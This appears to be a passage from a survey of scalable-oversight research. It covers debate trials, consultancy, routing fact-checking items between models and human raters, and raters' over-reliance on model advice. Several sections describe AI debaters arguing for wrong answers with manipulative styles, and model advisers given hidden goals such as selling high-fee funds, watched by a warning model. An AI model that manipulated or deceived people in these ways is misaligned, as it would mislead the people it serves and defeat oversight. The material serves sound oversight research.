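The proposal rests on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument and need only decide at each step whether the latest objection holds, without comparing every destination or hearing every consideration.

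An informed opponent can save the judge a great deal of searching. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser who must decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, a random check finds the problem one time in 50, and ten such checks miss it 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. An opponent who knows about the conflict can name it, so the organiser needs only one check.

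Irving and colleagues tested a version of this with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that could see only six pixels. Two programs that saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six that the programs chose. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the program arguing for the wrong digit did not have to name that digit in advance, because it could adapt its argument as the game went on. Debaters should therefore commit to their answers before they start arguing.

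The claim assumes that the judge will accept a sound refutation, but people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe and may ignore a refutation that contradicts them. The judge must also be able to settle the point on which the debate ends. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Even with a good judge, the honest debater has to know where the lie is, which is doubtful in very long arguments. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, selecting people who judge well and training them, but leave it to experiments to test whether people are good enough.

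### Trials with human judges

The first trials found no benefit from showing people the arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used questions from QuALITY, the set of long stories also used in the 2022 chat trial. Fourteen experienced writers each argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, supported by up to three short quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to pick the right answer. All of them could look at the story and, depending on the condition, they also saw the quotations for both answers, or the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments.

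This may have been because the two arguments did not respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers therefore added a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the quotations alone and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals. The rest of their answers were wrong or abstentions. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of a gain.

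Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made two large changes. They hid the story from the judge, and they recruited skilled debaters, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Their procedure is a useful template:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers and gives each answer a probability.
2. The debaters, whose sides are random, write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each may use 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 may be verified quotations.
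3. The judge updates the probabilities and may comment or put questions to either side. Each debater then replies in turn.
4. After any round, the judge may stop and give a final verdict.

The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Another round was worth its cost if it raised the probability on the right answer from 80% to 83%, for example. The scoring discouraged judges from dragging a debate out until they had seen most of the story. On average, the human debaters revealed only 3.5% of it.

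For comparison, judges from the same pool questioned a single consultant, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a consultant who had good reason to withhold it.

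The ten-point difference is barely statistically significant, and the researchers added the consultancy condition months after the debates began, so the two conditions are not perfectly comparable. Judges also saw the right answer after every session, which raters in real use would not. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared. GPT-4 often repeated quotations, and it argued so unconvincingly for wrong answers that judges did better when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

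Better prompting and selection changed that within a year. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, arguments were limited to 150 words each, and quotations were verified. The main test had 21 judges and 47 questions, and the judges received no feedback after their initial training.

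| Trial | Debaters | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | Up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% (quotations only) |
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | Quotations only | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 88% | 78% (consultancy), 60% (no help) |

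In Khan and colleagues' trial, letting judges ask questions between rounds made no difference to their accuracy. This is convenient because any number of raters can read a finished transcript whenever they like, which makes it much easier to use than a live exchange.

The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Judgements made with at least 75% confidence, about two-thirds of the total, were right 94% of the time. In the 2022 chat trial, by contrast, groups that were almost certain of their answers were often wrong. Combining up to six judgements per question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If the errors had been fully independent, accuracy would have been about 99%, so the judges shared few errors, unlike the fact-checkers, whose majority vote barely beat the average individual.

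Debaters caused most of the remaining mistakes. In 67% of the wrong verdicts, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Better debaters should choose better ones, and in tests with models as judges, more persuasive debaters did lead to more accurate verdicts, whereas more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones.

### How much depends on hidden information

In the trials where debate helped, the judge had not read the story. Almost any honest information about it would have been useful, so these trials can't show whether debate helps someone who has the same material as the debaters but understands it less well.

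*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations. Models replaced the human judges, which made it affordable to cover nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones.

On three of the tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. Debate made all but the weakest judge model more accurate on these tasks than answering without help. But every judge, including the weakest, was more accurate when it read the article itself than when it relied on the debate.

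Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judge and debaters had the same information. Debate slightly improved GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge but did not clearly improve Gemini 1.0 Pro's. It reduced the accuracy of the weakest judge, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Using three rounds instead of one made no significant difference.

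These judges may have been worse at following debates than people are. In Khan and colleagues' trial, human judges scored 88% on debates and model judges scored 76%. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates. Still, their results explain much of the disagreement between the human trials. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story and gained nothing from the arguments, while judges who could not see the story gained a lot.

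Judges may benefit less from the arguments in a debate than from the quotations. Khan and colleagues tested the two separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Arguments without quotations lowered its accuracy, and quotations without arguments gave much higher accuracy than the two together. Explaining the evidence apparently helped the wrong side more than the right one. This agrees with the first trial by Parrish and colleagues, in which people benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments. Debate may help mainly because two parties with opposite aims each pick out the evidence that suits them, so neither can hide important evidence.

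### Against a consultant who is usually right

A judge who always agrees with a model acting as a consultant scores 50% if the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, but matches the model's own accuracy if it gives its best answer. A model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of QuALITY questions correctly, so accepting its answers would have been at least as accurate as relying on human verdicts after a debate, which were correct 88% of the time. This does not undermine the result of Khan and colleagues, who were studying what happens when nobody can assume that the model is honest. But someone who wants correct labels from a mostly honest model would have done better without the debate.

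The fairer comparison is open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it believes. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no public test in which any method of scalable oversight had outperformed it with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. In their own experiment, 192 participants answered questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half also saw a model-written argument for each possible answer, a simple form of debate. This half scored 73%, against 69% for the other half and 75% for the model alone. With four questions per person, the four-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. There was also no exchange between the two sides, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer debates.

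Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it believes and the other has to oppose it. The judges were again models. They accepted an open consultant's answer almost regardless of whether it was right. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was no better than with open consultancy, and it was lower on the tasks with a hidden article.

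That trade-off may still be worthwhile for training, where the judge's most important job is to reject the model's mistakes. On the tasks with neither a hidden article nor images, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time, so in overall accuracy, each percentage point lost on its right answers cancels about five points gained on its wrong ones.

A further comparison shows how much of debate's advantage comes from the exchange itself. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads an argument for each answer, but neither side responds to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports these results for a language-model judge:

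| What the judge read | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One argument, for either answer | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| An argument for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all the improvement came from hearing both sides. On the harder ones, a second argument added 5.3 points and the exchange added another 3.7. Double consultancy is easier to run because the two arguments can be written separately, so it makes sense to try it before a full debate.

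### Persuasive style and private warnings

More persuasive debaters helped judges in the QuALITY experiments, but persuasion can also draw attention away from the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. Models argued both sides of each debate, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, in three speeches per side. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a manipulative style: technical jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or heavy reliance on facts the judge had seen first. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose who they thought was the culprit.

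The manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side using it. The study was too small to tell which style of manipulation worked best. The researchers had discarded manipulations that failed to sway any of six test models, so a typical debater's rhetoric may have a smaller effect. A debater trained to win could have a larger one, because training would reinforce whatever worked.

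The participants' accuracy is more worrying than the shift. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was roughly 52%, hardly better than chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

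Nobody judged these stories without a debate, so the trial can't show whether debate helped or did harm. The wrong suspect was also a tempting choice, because it was the innocent character whom earlier readers had most often suspected. Even so, accuracy was well below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' trial. In the detective debates, the two sides interpreted the same facts differently, and no single passage could settle the disagreement. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. People who reason well may be more likely to look at physical evidence, so asking everyone to do so might help less than these figures suggest.

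A simpler arrangement warns people about manipulation without arguing the opposing case. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest while talking to a model adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. For half of the participants, a second and weaker model followed the conversation and sent the participant a private warning when it detected possible manipulation. Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without warnings and 30.4% of the time with them.

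The warnings also lowered the share of good decisions by 8.6 points when the adviser was honest. If a bad decision costs the same in either case, and a share s of advisers are manipulative, the warnings pay off when

35.0 × s > 8.6 × (1 − s)

which means when s is above about 20%. With an adviser that is honest nine times out of ten, this warning system would do more harm than good, unless the manipulated decisions were much the costlier ones. The same problem faces any method that sets a second model against a first one that is usually right.

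### When to try debate

Debate is best suited to disputes that a rater could settle by reading a short passage from material they have no time to read in full. One example is a dispute over whether a thousand pages of contracts contain a clause that contradicts a model's summary. Software must be able to confirm that the quoted passage is genuine. A debater could still quote selectively, but the opponent can then quote the part left out.

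If raters could read the material with another half hour each, paying for that time is probably better than showing them a debate. If they can read it but lack the skill to understand it, as with advanced mathematics, there is little evidence yet that a debate will help them. Questions that depend on interpretation, such as a character's motives or the overall merit of an essay, are poor candidates for debate unless a pilot shows otherwise.

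A pilot should start with the cheapest version. One group of raters should see the model's answer and its reasons, and a second group should see only verified quotations chosen by each side. A third group can read one argument for each answer, and a fourth can read a full debate. The pilot should separately score the items the model got wrong, because a gain on those items may not show in the overall score.

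Researchers should set a few rules before judging starts. They should randomise which side speaks first on every item, not once per topic, and require judges to continue past the opening statements. In Michael and colleagues' trial, a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in debates came from judges who stopped after a single round, before either side could expose the other's false claims. Judges should also record the passage that decided their verdict. If they often can't name one, they are probably judging the debaters' style.

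## Dividing the judging between people and models

Critiques and debates change how a person judges an item, but a person still has to judge every one. A developer can instead let a model judge most items alone and pay people only for those the model is likely to get wrong. Routing means deciding, item by item, whose judgement to use. The usual signal is the model's own confidence:

1. Run the model on the same item many times and collect its verdicts.
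2. Take the most common verdict as the model's answer, and the share of runs that agree with it as the model's confidence. If 31 of 50 runs call a sentence accurate, the answer is "accurate" with 62% confidence.
3. On items with reference answers, check that the model's accuracy rises with its confidence, and measure people's accuracy at each level.
4. Choose a threshold. Accept the model's verdict above it and send the other items to people.

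Step 3 matters because a model with a misconception will repeat it in nearly every run and so appear confident.

Suppose routing sends a share s of the items to people, who judge a fraction h of them correctly, while the model would have judged a fraction m correctly. Compared with using the model for everything, overall accuracy changes by

s × (h − m)

People can therefore be worse than the model on the whole set and still improve the result, as long as they are better on the items they receive.

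### Google DeepMind's fact-checking trial

Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. One example is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference answer. Sophie Bridgers, one of the researchers, explained the choice of task in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk she gave before the results were ready. She said that factual errors are a realistic safety problem that people already find hard to check, and that the right answers are less open to dispute than judgements of quality.

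The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence, selected quotations and explained what they implied for each claim. It then called the sentence accurate only if every claim was. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded outputs that failed an automatic format check, which left 33 on average. Separately, 475 online workers rated the sentences without the model's help, though they could search the web.

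With the threshold at 62%, people received 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the set. The figures for the other 1,638 sentences in this table follow from the published ones:

| | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60.5% | about 92% | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, majority vote | 71.3% | about 82% | 80.6% |

People were worse than the model overall but about 11 points better on the sentences where it was unsure. Using their verdicts there gives

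87.7% + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 89.3%

In a later wave, raters saw evidence the model had found, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. That gives

87.7% + 0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5) ≈ 91.2%

which matches the reported 91.3% apart from rounding. The number of wrong verdicts fell from about 236 with the model alone to 205 with unaided people and 167 with assisted ones.

Routing also saves money because people rate fewer sentences. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, 280 sentences need about 1,500 ratings, compared with 10,500 for the full set. The assisted raters completed about 15 ratings an hour, so roughly 100 hours of work produced 70 more correct verdicts than the model gave alone, or about an hour and a half of work per additional correct verdict.

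The main limitation is that nobody reviews the model's confident mistakes. The model was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences above the threshold, so people never saw three-quarters of the final 167 errors. Even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. This matters more if the verdicts are used in training, because confident errors are likely to be systematic. Having people check a random sample of the confident items shows how frequent these errors are and what they have in common, though it won't correct many of them.

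### Ten versions of the interface

The researchers also wanted to know what help people should get with the low-confidence sentences. An assistant might well do harm there, because its own verdicts were less accurate than the raters'. They divided a pool of online workers into ten groups with no overlap, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output:

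- One group saw the model's search queries and the results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations that the model had selected as evidence. Software had checked that each quotation matched the search results word for word.
- Six saw various combinations of the model's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Whenever they saw the reasoning, they also saw the evidence behind it.
- One saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This was a debate without rebuttals.

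The groups rated all 611 sentences on which the model's confidence was 75% or lower. These are the results for individual ratings on the 280 sentences that routing would send to people:

| What raters saw | All 280 | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
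| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Opposing arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.

Showing raters evidence without a verdict was the only help that reliably raised overall accuracy. It raised accuracy by eight points where the model was right and did not lower it where the model was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts made raters even more accurate on the sentences the model got right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points on the ones it got wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

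Showing raters a verdict with a confidence figure but no reasoning also made them significantly less accurate on cases the model got wrong. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, seemed to make them somewhat less accurate on these cases too, but the effects were small enough to be due to chance.

The interface had warned raters in several places that the model could be wrong. A bonus for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the model got wrong, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, but raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did far worse than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

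Evidence probably helps because raters can use the model's quotations without accepting its conclusions. The model's conclusions were wrong on 40% of these 280 sentences, but the quotations were real and may sometimes have been sound evidence even when the conclusion was wrong. The debate experiments are consistent with this explanation, since judges benefited more from quotations than from the arguments built around them.

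Raters given only search results had similar material but had to find the useful passages themselves, and they took the longest per sentence. All forms of help made raters slower.

The opposing arguments did not help raters when the model was right or hurt them when it was wrong, so raters may have ignored them. The result is weak evidence about debate in general, because the arguments were twice as long as the next-longest version and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. It does suggest that having an ordinary fact-checking model argue for each answer is not worth the reading time.

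The best form of help depends on which sentences people receive. If the rates in the table held for any mix of sentences, reasoning with verdicts would produce higher accuracy than evidence alone whenever the model was right more than about 74% of the time. On the full set, where the model was right 87.7% of the time, raters would reach 81% with verdicts and 77% with evidence, so a trial without routing would favour verdicts. But both figures are below the model's own score, so raters should not be judging the full set. On the low-confidence sentences, where people are worth using, evidence alone produces higher accuracy. A team that plans to use routing should therefore choose the interface by testing it only on low-confidence sentences.

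### What happened when raters had practised

The difference between 89.3% and 91.3% overstates what the evidence contributed, because it also reflects practice. The ten groups were too small to give each sentence enough ratings for a majority vote, so the researchers reran the evidence version with 264 people and let earlier participants return. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, when people were newer to the task.

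The ten-group comparison is cleaner because all the groups worked during the same period. In that comparison, evidence raised individual accuracy by six points on the 280 sentences, or about 0.9 points on the full set (0.146 × 6). A majority vote could make the benefit larger or smaller, but about one point is the safer estimate of how much evidence helped inexperienced raters.

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of experience more directly in a later wave, which drew on the same pool of workers, many of whom had by then done similar tasks for this team or others. About 470 people took part in each of four conditions, and the same person could take part in more than one. The accuracy of individuals working unaided rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The gain on the low-confidence sentences was slightly larger than the gain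 earlier raters had got from evidence.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these practised raters. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The overall scores with routing and majority votes were:

| Practised raters' help with low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
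| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Every version still did better than the model alone. Routing continued to help when the raters' skill changed, but assistance no longer did. The researchers also tried giving people different help at different confidence levels, which didn't improve results either.

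Practised raters may have learned to find good sources themselves, which would make the model's selection redundant. But people who return to a task may also be better at it than those who leave, and some raters may have seen a few of the sentences before, because all the waves used the same ones. Majority votes were right 85.8% of the time in the later wave, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the first wave's figure as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.

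Whatever the cause, a one-day trial with new raters is a poor guide to a labelling operation that will run for months. Relying on one here would have meant choosing evidence that soon stopped helping, or verdicts that harmed practised raters in a way the trial could not have detected. It is worth keeping a small group of raters unaided throughout, comparing them with the assisted raters on items with reference answers, and dropping the help if the assisted raters no longer do better. Training may also cost less than an assistant, and on these sentences practice helped about as much.

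### Choosing the threshold

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best-performing on the same 1,918 sentences they used to report the result. This exaggerates the gain somewhat, because the best of many thresholds on any one sample performs well partly by luck, and they list it as a key limitation. The problem is limited here, since a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the model alone, but a new project should set the threshold on one set of items and measure accuracy on another.

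There is a simple rule for where the threshold should go. Let x be the probability the model gives to a statement being true, adjusted so that statements rated at 70% really are true 70% of the time. Accepting the model's verdict is then right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be people's accuracy on statements with that rating, when they can see it. People should get the statement when

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

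*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimated this curve in a separate fact-checking experiment. In 2024, 1,501 people judged statements drawn from Wikipedia with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, which had no web access. At x = 0.5, where the model's verdict is no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. People were more accurate than the model when x was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, following the model would have been more accurate than asking a person who could see its probability.

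The researchers then tested the resulting policies on 2,000 new people, each of whom worked under all of them:

| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the model's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the model's probability | 72.3% |
| Model alone | 73.3% |
| Routing, people not shown its probability | 74.7% |
| Routing, people shown its probability | 74.9% |

Routing beat the model alone by 1.6 points. Showing people the probability on the items routed to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This small gain fits the finding that a model's conclusions are of little use where it is unsure. When people judged every item, seeing the probability helped them a good deal, but they still did worse than the model.

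The problem was mostly overconfidence. Of the statements that people in the first stage marked as certainly false, 29% were true. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found a related difficulty among professional radiologists, who on average did not improve when they saw a model's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Routing avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to weigh a confident prediction against their own opinion.

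A team may instead want a guarantee about the verdicts it accepts without review. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) offers one for models that judge other models' outputs. It accepts a model's verdict only above a tested level of confidence and otherwise passes the item to a stronger model, though the item could equally go to a person. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, describe the way it sets the threshold:

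1. Choose a target, such as at least 90% agreement with human labels, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 5%.
2. Start with a very high threshold. Count the labelled items above it and how often the model disagrees with the labels.
3. Calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. If this rate is within the target, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the last threshold that passes.

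For example, if 200 labelled items lie above a threshold, the model may differ from the labels on at most 12 of them (6%). This limit is stricter than the permitted 10% because a small sample could look good by luck. With fewer than 29 items above the threshold, even matching every label is not enough.

This procedure works well only if disagreement becomes less common as confidence rises. Jin and colleagues plotted GPT-4's agreement with people against two common measures of its confidence and found that higher confidence did not always mean higher agreement. The procedure can then stop too early, at a group of unreliable verdicts, even though verdicts with lower confidence are more reliable. To fix this, they train a small separate model to rank items by how likely the judge is to agree with people, based on how the judge's verdict changes when the prompt contains different sets of labelled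 examples.

The guarantee covers only agreement with human labels, so a verdict that repeats a mistake ordinary raters share will count as correct. Reliable accepted verdicts also don't show that people will do better than the model on the remaining items, which has to be measured separately.

### The two conditions for routing

Routing needs a confidence measure that tends to be lower when the model is wrong. The confidence values don't have to be accurate, because a team can correct them using items with reference answers. If the model is right on 70% of the verdicts it makes with 90% confidence, the team can treat 90% as 70%. But if right and wrong verdicts have the same spread of confidence, no correction will separate them, and routing will send people an arbitrary selection of items. That lowers overall accuracy, since people are usually less accurate than the model.

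The other requirement is that people and the model make mistakes on different items. In the Google DeepMind trial, the model's accuracy was about 32 points lower on the low-confidence sentences than on the rest, while people's was only 11 points lower. If people's accuracy had dropped as much as the model's, it would have been about 50% on those 280 sentences, and having people judge them would have reduced the overall score by 1.5 points. Even a perfectly reliable confidence measure would not have helped in that case, because it would only have identified items that neither people nor the model could judge.

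A quick way to check this requirement before building a router is to measure the opportunity, the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found both problems together, and routing added only 0.4 points.

Better models make both requirements harder to meet. In an August 2026 version of their fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web search replaced GPT-4o and people's accuracy at each probability stayed the same. The newer model scores 86.4% alone. The best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, and the gain over the model alone would shrink to about 0.4 percentage points. A person would be only slightly more likely than the model to get most of those statements right, because they lie near the edge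 of the range in which people do better.

Errors in the reference answers make even that estimate uncertain. The researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes, and 12 came from reference answers that were wrong or ambiguous. At that level of accuracy, a team may need to recheck its reference answers before it can tell whether routing helps.

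## Detecting and limiting over-reliance on the assistant

Routing sends people the items the model is least sure about. Paying someone to judge these items makes sense only if they will sometimes overrule the model when it is wrong, and advice from the same model makes that less likely. Raters over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong advice on items they would have judged better alone. This is easy to miss because raters who follow the same advice agree with each other and often score higher overall.

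### Two biases and the traces they leave

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to anything that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief and discount the rest, whatever the source of the belief. A rater who accepts a wrong answer without checking it shows automation bias, while one who checks it for twenty minutes and becomes more confident in it may be showing confirmation bias.

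Comparing how often raters accept the model's answer when it is right and when it is wrong can reveal automation bias. The smaller the difference, the less the raters are judging for themselves. Bias may also be present if combining raters' votes stops improving accuracy, because they share the model's mistakes, or if individual raters' scores cluster around the model's own.

Confirmation bias shows up only if raters report their confidence twice, once after seeing the model's answer and again after checking it. If they weigh the evidence properly, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average. Suppose a rater starts out 75% sure of an answer because the model is right that often. The subject is hard, so a search turns up no contradiction 90% of the time when the answer is right and 75% of the time when it is wrong. The odds that the answer is right then become

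3 × 0.90 / 0.75 = 3.6 if the search finds no contradiction

3 × 0.10 / 0.25 = 1.2 if it finds one

These odds correspond to confidence of 78% and 55%. Over many wrong answers, the rater's average confidence would fall from 75% to about 72%. Finding nothing against an answer is therefore a reason to be only slightly more confident in it.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues took both readings in their main experiment. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants went through three steps:

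1. They read the question and set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and set the slider again.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and set the slider a final time.

In step 2, half of the participants also received guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word. The guidance gave high priority to looking up the exact meaning of each of the two words and low priority to checking for idioms.

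GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have been at least as accurate and, if participants took the suggested 20 minutes per question, would have saved about 1,700 hours of research.

The guidance may have failed because much of it was poor. A model that can't identify its own errors is badly placed to direct people to them. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to review the research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for the 12 questions it got wrong. The experts judged that 39% of these suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer, as would 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

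Recchia and colleagues report in the longer version of the paper that ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 points in the main experiment. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved the scores of both weak and strong researchers towards GPT-4's own, though ten people are too few to be sure.

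During the research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so they had picked up some sign of the mistakes. But many treated finding no contradiction as support for an answer. One participant who became surer of a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another could not follow the legal material and sided with the model because they thought it was usually right.

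That second participant behaved sensibly, because someone who can't tell which answer is right scores best by copying a model that is right 75% of the time. Paying for accuracy therefore does not solve the problem. In the second wave of the experiment, participants received $15 for almost every correct answer, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

The experiment does not prove that confirmation bias was the cause. GPT-4 learned from text much like what participants found online, so the questions it got wrong may be ones where the easiest sources to find are misleading. People who had never seen its answer might then have reached the same wrong answers. Having a large group do the research without seeing the answer would separate the two explanations, but the study had only those ten people. Under either explanation, an extra 20 minutes of checking can make raters surer of a wrong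 answer, which is a problem for anyone collecting ratings.

### Showing the model's two likeliest answers

One possible remedy is to show raters an alternative alongside the model's preferred answer. Xu and colleagues tried this after finding that routing alone achieved little. Their 1,886 items included factual questions, long stories, difficult exam questions and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. On the 952 test items, GPT-5 mini was right 68.9% of the time, and a vote among unaided people was right 49.9% of the time. Routing reached 69.3%, or four more correct items than the model alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a true effect that small, so the true gain may be zero.

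Routing could help only a little, because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the items. The model's confidence also didn't identify those items. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues then selected the items on which the model was least confident and showed new raters its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Three people judged each of 122 test items:

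| Accuracy on uncertain items | Unaided | With two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings, all 122 items | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| Individual ratings, 46 items the model got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Individual ratings, 76 items the model got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| Vote of three, all 122 items | 35.2% | 38.5% |

The model alone scored 37.7%, about the same as individual raters with help. Two-thirds of the raters' ten-point gain came from items the model got right, although those made up little more than a third of the set. Their gain on the items the model got wrong could easily be due to chance.

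Voting added almost seven points when people worked unaided and almost nothing when they had the model's suggestions, which suggests that they were copying the same answers. Xu and colleagues confirmed this directly, finding that raters adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, raters who adopted a suggestion were still right 22.0% of the time, because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Those who rejected both suggestions were right 28.9% of the time.

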